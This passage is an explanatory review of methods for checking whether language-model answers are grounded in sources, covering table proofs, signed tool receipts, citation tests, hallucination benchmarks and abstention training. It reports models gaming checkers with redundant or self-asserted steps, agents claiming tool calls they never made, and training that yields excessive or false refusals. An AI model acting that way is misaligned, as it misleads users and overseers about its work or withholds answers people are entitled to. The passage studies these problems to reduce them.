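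| Method | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 |
| All the tools | 113 |
| Only the tools on a list prepared for each table | 114 |
| EG-VAR, with the same list and a prepared goal | 120 |

As Ren acknowledges, proof checking alone does not explain the six extra correct answers. A prepared goal already specifies the column, the filter and the calculation, while the model with tools alone had to work these out from the question. One question was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The prepared goal specified a date, 27 November 1954, but the model with tools answered 08:36, which is arguably the better reading of "time". In another case the model made a real mistake, counting 40 people when only 14 met the condition.

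Each question also needed only 1.1 pieces of evidence on average, so the perfect score provides little information about chains that combine many records.

Strictness can also make a system abstain where a less strict one answers correctly. Ren describes a question that needed a kind of sum for which the table had no lift. EG-VAR abstained, while the model with tools used a different operation and happened to get the right number.

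### Tables with false entries

Ren next changed one or two values in real tables to contradict what a model would remember. In one table, Egypt's population became 12, while Yemen's stayed at about 25 million. In all three attempts, Sonnet looked up both figures and still answered that Egypt had more people. Adding "According to the table below" to the question did not change its answer. EG-VAR answered "Yemen".

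The next table shows how many answers out of 20 agreed with the altered data. Some changes were drastic, as with Egypt, and others were only 10% to 25%.

| Method | Drastic, Sonnet 4.6 | Drastic, Haiku 4.5 | Slight, Sonnet 4.6 | Slight, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Listed tools | 16 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

This test rewards answers that follow a false source. Egypt has more people than Yemen, so the Sonnet answer scored as a failure was true, and EG-VAR's verified answer was grounded but false. A population of 12 is an obvious error, and the most useful response would be to report it, but the scoring had no category for that.

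A model should still follow the record when the record is correct and the model's memory is wrong. Ana's employer would want it to follow the handbook over its general memory of leave rules. But the results don't show that this requires a proof checker, since Haiku, the smaller model, followed the altered data in all 40 cases with tools alone.

Sonnet's failures with tools were also limited to a few topics. Before the runs, Ren had set the criterion that the model with listed tools should fail in at least three of five subject areas. Under drastic changes it failed in only one, country populations. Ren reported this and designed the set with slight changes, where the failures with tools came from two comparisons, Egypt with Yemen and Madrid's economy with Berlin's.

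### Results when a model writes the goal

Users ask questions in ordinary language, so in practice a model has to write the formal goal. When Ren repeated the 120 questions with Sonnet writing the goals, it wrote the wrong goal for four (3.3%), and Lean accepted a proof of each wrong goal. The second column below shows the results after the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 retried some of the questions.

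| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | After retries with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matched the key | 101 | 105 |
| Different answer, under another defensible reading that the model had recorded | 5 | 5 |
| Different answer, which Ren attributes to a fault in the benchmark | 2 | 2 |
| Different answer, because the goal was wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Abstained after Lean rejected the proof | 3 | 6 |
| Failed to produce a goal or finish a proof | 5 | 0 |

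Opus retried only the nine questions on which Sonnet had written a wrong goal or failed to finish. Its error rate of 1.7% (2 of 120) is therefore accurate only if it would have made no mistakes on the other 111.

With Sonnet writing the goals, EG-VAR matched the key on 101 questions, compared with 114 for Sonnet with the listed tools and no proofs. Abstentions explain only part of the difference, since EG-VAR matched the key on 90% of the 112 questions it answered, against 95% for the tools alone. Its figure rises to 96% if we also accept the seven disputed answers. In this test, the formal goals and proofs did not clearly make the answers more accurate, but they did make each answer traceable to particular cells.

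A "verified" answer can still be wrong if the goal misstates the question. One question asked how many hurricanes occurred in September. The month column had entries such as "September 1979", but the goal required an exact match with "September", so the verified answer was 9 instead of 19. Another question asked about mountains of at least 3,000 metres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The goal left out the country, although the model's notes listed it as a condition. Ren suggests a program that compares the notes with the goal, which would catch the second kind of mistake but not the first.

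Both answers comply with the two theorems but are still hallucinations as defined here, because the sentence the user reads does not follow from the table. EG-VAR moves the risk from invented values to mistranslated questions.

### Receipts for tool calls

EG-VAR needs a formal goal for every question and a set of lifts for every table. A lighter approach checks only whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, used its tools the way it says it did. An agent might say that the personnel system gives Ana's start date as March 2024 when it never opened that system.

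*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a receipt for each tool call. The runtime runs the tool and records its name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output. It then signs the receipt with a secret key the model doesn't have, so the model cannot forge one. In its answer, the model labels each claim by type and cites the relevant receipt. NabaOS checks each type differently.

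| Type of claim | Example | What NabaOS checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you three emails" | The number and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison | "Alice wrote more often than Ben" | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "Reuters expects rates to rise" | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
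| Absence | "No emails matched" | The search returned nothing |
| No evidence | "The project will probably succeed" | Nothing; NabaOS flags the claim |

NabaOS does not check that the conclusion of an inference follows from its premises. If an agent looked up Ana's start date and wrongly inferred that she has 8 months' service, the claim would pass because the start date is in a receipt. The rule for outside sources is equally weak, because an agent can fetch a page that doesn't support the claim. A logic solver could catch the mistake about Ana's service by using the facts in the receipt as premises.

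The signature also covers less than Basu claims. According to the paper, changing the number of results would invalidate it, but in the printed formula it covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. An auditor would therefore have to recompute the number of results and the extracted facts from the original output. This matters little if only the model might be wrong, since it cannot edit receipts, but more if someone tampers with the stored files.

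Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. Checking each response took less than 15 milliseconds. Looking up a receipt and comparing two numbers are exact operations, so the misses presumably came from errors in identifying the claims in the text. Inserted errors, such as "5 emails" in place of "3", may be easier to catch than the mistakes models make on their own.

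NabaOS relies on the model to supply the labels. Claude did so in about 92% of responses and GPT-4 in 88%, and NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as entirely ungrounded. Some agents use tools outside the runtime's control, which leaves no receipts, so NabaOS re-fetches the web addresses they cite. This caught 78.4% of invented addresses.

The zero-knowledge proofs in Basu's title are a cryptographic method for showing that a particular model computed a particular output. They take minutes per query and would certify any output that the model computed correctly, including a hallucination.

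### Removing the cited passage

Neither a receipt nor a lift can establish that a source written in ordinary prose supports a claim. One test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the claim is still supported.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to chains of thought. For each step, a model cites the passages it relies on and states its confidence, *o*. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text supports the step, once with the full text (*p*₁) and once with the cited passages replaced by "REDACTED" (*p*₀). The layout stays the same, so a difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ should come from the missing content.

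The test then compares two quantities, measured in bits, using a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The evidence required is *D*(*o*, *p*₀), and the evidence observed is *D*(*p*₁, *p*₀). The test flags a step if the evidence observed is less than the evidence required. The table applies the formula to four steps, each with a stated confidence of 90%, using invented values for the verifier's probabilities.

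| Step and cited passage | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Required | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leave rule, citing the page that states it | 10% | 95% | 2.54 | 2.88 | Passes |
| "Her manager must approve", citing Ana's start date | 60% | 60% | 0.33 | 0 | Flagged |
| "A year has 12 months", citing the leave rule | 80% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.14 | Passes |
| "Her manager must approve", citing a page that denies it | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.48 | Passes |

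The first two results are what we want, but the others show problems with the formula. Above *p*₀, *D* increases with *p*. So when *o* and *p*₁ are both above *p*₀, a step passes exactly when *p*₁ is at least *o*, however little the support dropped, which is why the third step passes. *D* also increases as a probability falls below *p*₀, so a step can pass because a passage counts against it, as in the fourth row. The verifier also labels steps as entailed or contradicted, and that label should catch the fourth. A simpler rule would require *p*₁ to be high and *p*₀ to be low.

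Karim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with a fixed target of 75% in place of the stated confidence. They removed the evidence in several ways and required an answer to pass each time. Only 21.1% of the answers passed, and 83.3% of these were correct, compared with 61.5% of the flagged answers. With no evidence, the verifier's probability averaged about 4%, far below the target. Passing therefore probably depended mostly on whether *p*₁ reached 75%, which the verifier could have determined without removing any evidence.

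In an easier task, Mistral-7B had to recall a value from earlier in a long text. With 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in between, every answer that passed the check was correct, but so were 97.0% of those it flagged. With 2,048 tokens, the check separated correct from incorrect answers much better: 99.5% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 63.7% of those flagged.

Removing a passage can also make a good citation look unnecessary. If two pages of the handbook state the leave rule and a step cites only one, the other still supports the step after the cited page is removed. The test also measures whether the verifier needs the passage, not whether the model used it to write the step. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reach an answer first and add a suitable citation afterwards.

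### Invented references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the reference is wrong or doesn't exist, or because a real source doesn't support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of failure. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. Except in programming, the model being tested must support its factual claims with citations in the text.

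An automated judge extracts claims with their citations, searches for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. Reading the full text matters because a real source can fail to support the claim that cites it. For example, one claim cites SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

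The table gives the share of claims that failed, with and without web search. For programming, it gives the share of responses that used a package, function or option that doesn't exist.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
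| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus 4.5 on programming. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Within the families tested, larger and newer models generally had lower hallucination rates.

The hallucination rates without search can include cases where a model, citing sources from memory, states something true but attaches the wrong reference. However, the judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model does not lose points for factual claims it leaves uncited.

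For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting that share from the total leaves the share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them.

| Model | Reference failed | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
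| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. A program that only checked whether references exist would have missed 88% of GPT-5.2's failures with search (46.2 of 52.6).

Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore reflect its choice of easier sources as well as more careful reading.

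Some of the failures are probably the judge's mistakes. Two people also labelled about 120 claims by whether the source supported them. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge also normally receives only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, so it could miss support elsewhere in a long paper.

More reasoning did not reliably lower the failure rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 failed on between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. With more effort, both models wrote answers with more claims and references, which created more opportunities for error.

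In the domains with citations, failure rates rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Each new prompt contains the whole conversation, so an uncorrected reference remains as apparent evidence for the next answer.

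## Getting the model to revise a step or say it does not know

After a check flags "Her manager must approve", the software can return the flag to the model and prompt it for a revision. The model could respond in four ways.

| Response | Revised text | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find support | "Her manager must approve (handbook, page 12)" | Page 12 may not support the claim |
| Weaken the claim | "The handbook does not state whether her manager must approve" | The search may have missed the relevant page |
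| Drop the step | "She may take 10 days" | The employer may have the rule but not have recorded it |
| Abstain | "I don't know whether she may take leave" | The handbook may settle the question after all |

The weaker claim is the most useful to Ana because she still gets the supported answer and also learns what to ask her manager. A solver can confirm this claim by showing that the handbook entails neither that approval is necessary nor that it isn't. Dropping the step is the easiest way to pass, since a check examines only the steps that remain. But if the answer depends on the flagged step, dropping it leaves the conclusion unsupported. The model should then abstain unless it can find support.

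Some systems, such as Ren's EG-VAR, abstain automatically when they cannot finish a proof. Developers have to train an ordinary chatbot to abstain, but the usual training tends to teach it to guess.

### VeriCoT's self-correction experiment

When VeriCoT rejected a chain, Feng and colleagues returned it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written it. For every step, the model received the formula, the proposed premises, the error label and the solver's results. In a second version, it also received a language model's judgement of each premise. The model then rewrote the chain, and VeriCoT checked the new version.

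| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed, before revision | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| After revision, solver's results only | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| After revision, with premise judgements | 60.6% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Correct answers among all chains, before revision | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| After revision, solver's results only | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| After revision, with premise judgements | 73.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |

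Many more chains passed, but the answers hardly improved. With premise judgements, about 62 more of the 400 ProofWriter chains passed, while about 8 fewer had correct answers. On BioASQ, about 39 more passed and 3 fewer were correct. On SARA, about 29 more passed and 4 more were correct. Differences of a few answers could easily be due to chance.

Feng and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the share of chains that both pass and have a correct answer. With premise judgements, this share rose from 42.5% to 54.8% on ProofWriter, from 21.3% to 30.9% on BioASQ and from 13.2% to 19.7% on SARA. But it can rise even if no answers change, because a chain that already had a correct answer is counted once it passes.

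### Better grounded or easier to verify

Only rejected chains went back to the model, so we can work out how well the revised chains did. The table uses the version with premise judgements.

| Correct answers among | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed the first time | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Rejected chains, before revision | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| The same chains, after revision | 57% | 79% | 80% |
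| Chains that passed only after revision | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Chains that failed again | 48% | 79% | 80% |

On ProofWriter, passing after revision was weaker evidence of a correct answer than passing at the first attempt, but it was still some evidence. On the other two datasets, chains that passed after revision were correct only slightly more often than chains that failed twice.

Revision could have improved grounding despite these figures. Removing the invented approval step from Ana's chain, for example, would make the chain better grounded without changing the answer. Feng and colleagues also found that revision reduced ungrounded steps and contradictions but left translation failures about as common as before. If the model had only learned to write sentences that are easier to translate, we would expect translation failures to fall too.

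However, an "ungrounded" label can disappear because the model has written out a missing premise, whether or not that premise has a source. The version of VeriCoT without a premise stage shows how large this effect could be. In that version, steps that state facts need only be consistent with what came before, so a model can supply a missing premise by stating it as a fact. After revision, the pass rate rose from 3.3% to 30.7% on ProofWriter, from 2.9% to 29.7% on BioASQ and from 0.6% to 16.1% on SARA, while accuracy fell slightly on ProofWriter and BioASQ.

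Some chains would also pass on a second attempt by luck. Asking the model to rewrite rejected chains without feedback would show how many. Luck matters more as a system allows more attempts. Suppose a checker misses 23% of unsupported claims, as the best trained checkers do, and a model rewrites an unsupported claim until it passes. If the checker's errors on the rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. Errors on similar sentences are probably related, which would lower this figure, but a model that can see why each version failed may raise it. A system should therefore limit the number of attempts and abstain when they run out.

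### Training on chains that pass

Feedback given when the model answers has to be repeated for every question. Feng and colleagues also tried to change the model itself by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained one version on randomly chosen chains and another on chains that had passed both the solver's tests and the premise judge. They then trained the second version further on pairs of chains for the same question, one that passed and one that failed, so that it would prefer chains that pass.

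| Training | BioASQ, passed | BioASQ, correct | ProofWriter, passed | ProofWriter, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Verified chains | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Verified chains, then pairs | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Training on verified chains produced more accurate answers than training on random chains, but it did not produce more chains that passed the check. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to verified chains having correct answers more often. If that is the reason, selecting chains with an answer key would work too, and the check is mainly useful where no key exists. Training on pairs raised pass rates by about 4 points but barely changed accuracy. ProofWriter's answers are either true or false, so even the best accuracy there is close to chance.

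### Why models guess

A model that receives a flag can abstain, but it may have learned to guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this guessing to two stages of training. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, so their argument concerns false claims rather than ungrounded ones.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and count a statement as "recognized as valid" if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, roughly:

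error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognizing − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid responses to a question and |*E*| the number of wrong ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the training text always answers such questions but never mentions this person, the model cannot tell the right date from the others. Its error rate in the recognition test is then 50%, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 99% minus δ when generating answers.

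Real training text mentions some birthdays often, some once and some never. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether Ana's employer requires a manager's approval is a similar fact, since little in the training text besides a direct statement would reveal it.

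This explains errors about facts that the model never learned, but not the many errors that Hu and colleagues found about facts a model gets right when asked about them separately. Kalai and colleagues also discuss models that are poor at a task. In ten trials, for example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

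Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished system. A program that answers only from a correct database and otherwise abstains never states a falsehood, but it would have a large δ because its output would not resemble its training text.

The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to express uncertainty, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a reasonable-looking answer with errors.

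OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that tests contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which models developers build and promote. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails to find the answer.

### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a threshold of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is:

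*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so a model that is 75% sure breaks even: 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which appears to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 75% sure | If 90% sure |
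|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

Some school examinations already subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest two changes to earlier proposals for scoring language models this way. First, the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a model could reasonably answer either cautiously or boldly. Second, the penalty should apply in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

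The rule rewards truth and accurate confidence, not groundedness. If 95% of employers require a manager's approval, a model could state that Ana's employer requires it and score well on average at a threshold of 75%, even though her handbook contains no such requirement. To reward groundedness, the examiner would have to count a claim as correct only if the knowledge base entails it. The threshold would then apply to the model's confidence that it can find support for the claim.

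### Training a model to abstain

Developers can build a similar penalty into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to each question and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the training compares each response with the average for its question. Early in training, many questions get a mix of wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstaining scores above the average on these questions, so the model quickly learns to abstain more. In some runs it ended up abstaining on every question, and it then had nothing to learn from because all its responses got the same score.

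KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one response in the question's group is correct, correct answers score 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, which encourages the model to answer rather than abstain. In the second, every question uses KARL's reward.

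The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The last two columns give its score per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with penalties of 1 and 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
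| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model, which is the comparison Gao and colleagues emphasize. But training with a right-or-wrong reward produced a share of correct answers 13.6 points higher than KARL's. Compared with that version, abstaining lost KARL about one correct answer for every two wrong answers it avoided.

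Of these four versions, right-or-wrong training scores highest if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, KARL if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the fixed reward if it is larger. With a penalty of 3, the fixed reward scores barely more than a model that always abstains. None of these models was given the penalty in advance, and one that was might choose better when to abstain.

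The trade-off was harsher for Qwen2.5-7B. The fixed reward cut its correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9% of questions, and the model abstained on 83.0%. KARL raised correct answers to 26.3%, but the model still answered 24.2% of questions wrongly, nearly half of those it answered. KARL's effect on Llama also carried over to biomedical questions from BioASQ, which were not part of the training. Llama's wrong answers there fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its correct answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%.

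KARL counts a question as answerable if the model gets it right even once, and for such a question abstaining scores no better than being wrong. KARL therefore rewards guessing even when the model is right only once in eight attempts. The problem would be worse with yes-or-no questions, since a model that chose at random would almost always be right at least once in eight attempts.

The model also had no documents to consult, so its correct answers were not grounded in the sense used here. KARL trains a model to abstain when its memory is likely to fail, but Ana's employer needs a model that abstains when the handbook doesn't settle the question.

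### Rewarding supported steps

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, come closer to this by giving the model documents. For some questions, a document needed for the answer is missing, so the correct response is "I don't know." A false refusal is an abstention on a question that the documents do answer.

FaithRL sets its rewards from the model's performance before training. If the model was originally correct on a share *x* of questions and wrong on a share *y*, then a correct response scores *y*, a false refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*x*. On an answerable question, guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right exceeds *x*/(*x* + *y*). This threshold is the original model's accuracy on the questions it answered, so a more accurate model has to be more confident before it answers. Figures for the training benchmark, MuSiQue, put the threshold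 at about 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B.

FaithRL also checks the steps, using a language model to compare each one with a list of the facts needed for the answer. It credits only the supported steps in responses that do better than average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in responses that do worse. This leaves little credit for a lucky guess and little penalty for good reasoning that ends in a mistake.

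The next table averages the results over three benchmarks whose questions combine facts from several documents. "Correct" includes proper refusals.

| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, false refusals | Llama, wrong | Qwen, correct | Qwen, false refusals | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 7.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 80.7% | 3.2% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 2.8% | 14.4% |
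| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 81.2% | 5.7% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 10.3% | 7.3% |

For Llama, FaithRL gave more correct responses and fewer wrong ones than a right-or-wrong reward. For Qwen, it reduced wrong answers by 7.1 points but increased false refusals by 7.5. The fixed reward caused much less abstention here than in Gao and colleagues' tests, probably because the documents let the models answer most questions.

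The penalty for wrong answers did more to reduce errors than the step check. When Gui and colleagues added only the new rewards to Qwen's ordinary training, wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 8.8%, but correct responses also fell, from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding only the step check reduced wrong answers to 12.0% and correct responses to 77.8%. Using both reduced wrong answers to 7.3% and nearly restored correct responses, to 82.4%.

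Training with the step check as a reward raised the share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning from 51.4% to 82.5%, while the other two rewards produced no meaningful increase. But the check needs a list of the necessary facts for each training question. Unlike MuSiQue, an employer's handbook does not supply the material for such lists.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

When a check supplies the reward, the model learns to write whatever the check accepts. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a trained entailment model to score each step against a supplied text. Their method shares the name FaithRL with a different method. They found that small reasoning models began to write steps that were correct but added nothing. For example, a chain about Ana might state in three different ways that she started in March 2024, and all three steps would be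 grounded but none would help to determine her leave.

Their remedy compares each accepted step with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the later step loses some of its reward, and the penalty grows each time the model repeats the point. A second penalty applies to repeated phrases. Neither penalty tests relevance, so both would probably miss steps that are new and true but irrelevant.

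Nie and colleagues also use flagged steps during training. When the checker rejects a step, the software cuts the chain off just before it and has the model write a new continuation. Training then compares the two versions, which differ only from that point on. The new continuations were the most important part of the method. With the full method, the judge rated 79.8% of answers from the smallest DeepSeek model (1.5 billion parameters) as faithful to the text. That fell to 67.2% without the new continuations and to 77.9% without the penalty for uninformative steps.

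Rewarding only the answer is not a safe alternative. In the same model, it made final answers more faithful but reasoning chains less faithful, because a correct answer rewarded every step before it. To test whether bad steps matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the faulty steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. That figure overstates the usual risk, because the researchers chose the hardest of five questions for each case.

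A model trained with a checker may learn only to pass that checker, so testing whether it has improved requires a different one. Nie and colleagues trained with one checker model and tested with another, Qwen3-32B. On news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences in chains with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This is good evidence that the improvement was not specific to the first checker, but both checkers could miss the same errors, and people would have to read a sample to find them.

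In a separate test on 39,876 questions, however, Gui and colleagues used a larger language model to identify chains in which every step was faithful to the supplied documents. The number of such chains fell from 14,355 before training to 10,208 after. The criterion differs from the one used in training, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, a higher share of supported steps did not produce more fully supported chains, and VeriCoT accepts a chain only if every step passes.

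### What a hallucination rate divides by

Published hallucination rates can hide the trade-off between answering and abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy as a share of all questions. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to these instead of abstaining.

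| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 24 | 36 | 24/60 = 40% |

In this invented example, model A has twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives a third as many wrong answers. To estimate how often an answer will be false, a reader can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, which yields 8% for A (8 of 98) and 38% for B (24 of 64).

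The blog Live in the Future overlooks this difference. It divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concludes that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. That is impossible, because the model failed to answer only 43% of the questions correctly. The hallucination rate is a share of that 43%, so the model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for every correct answer. It abstained or gave an incomplete answer on only about 6%.

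The blog also lists hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the figures show that models of similar general ability can differ widely in how readily they abstain. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5.5 would lose about 54 points per 100 questions, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would lose none.
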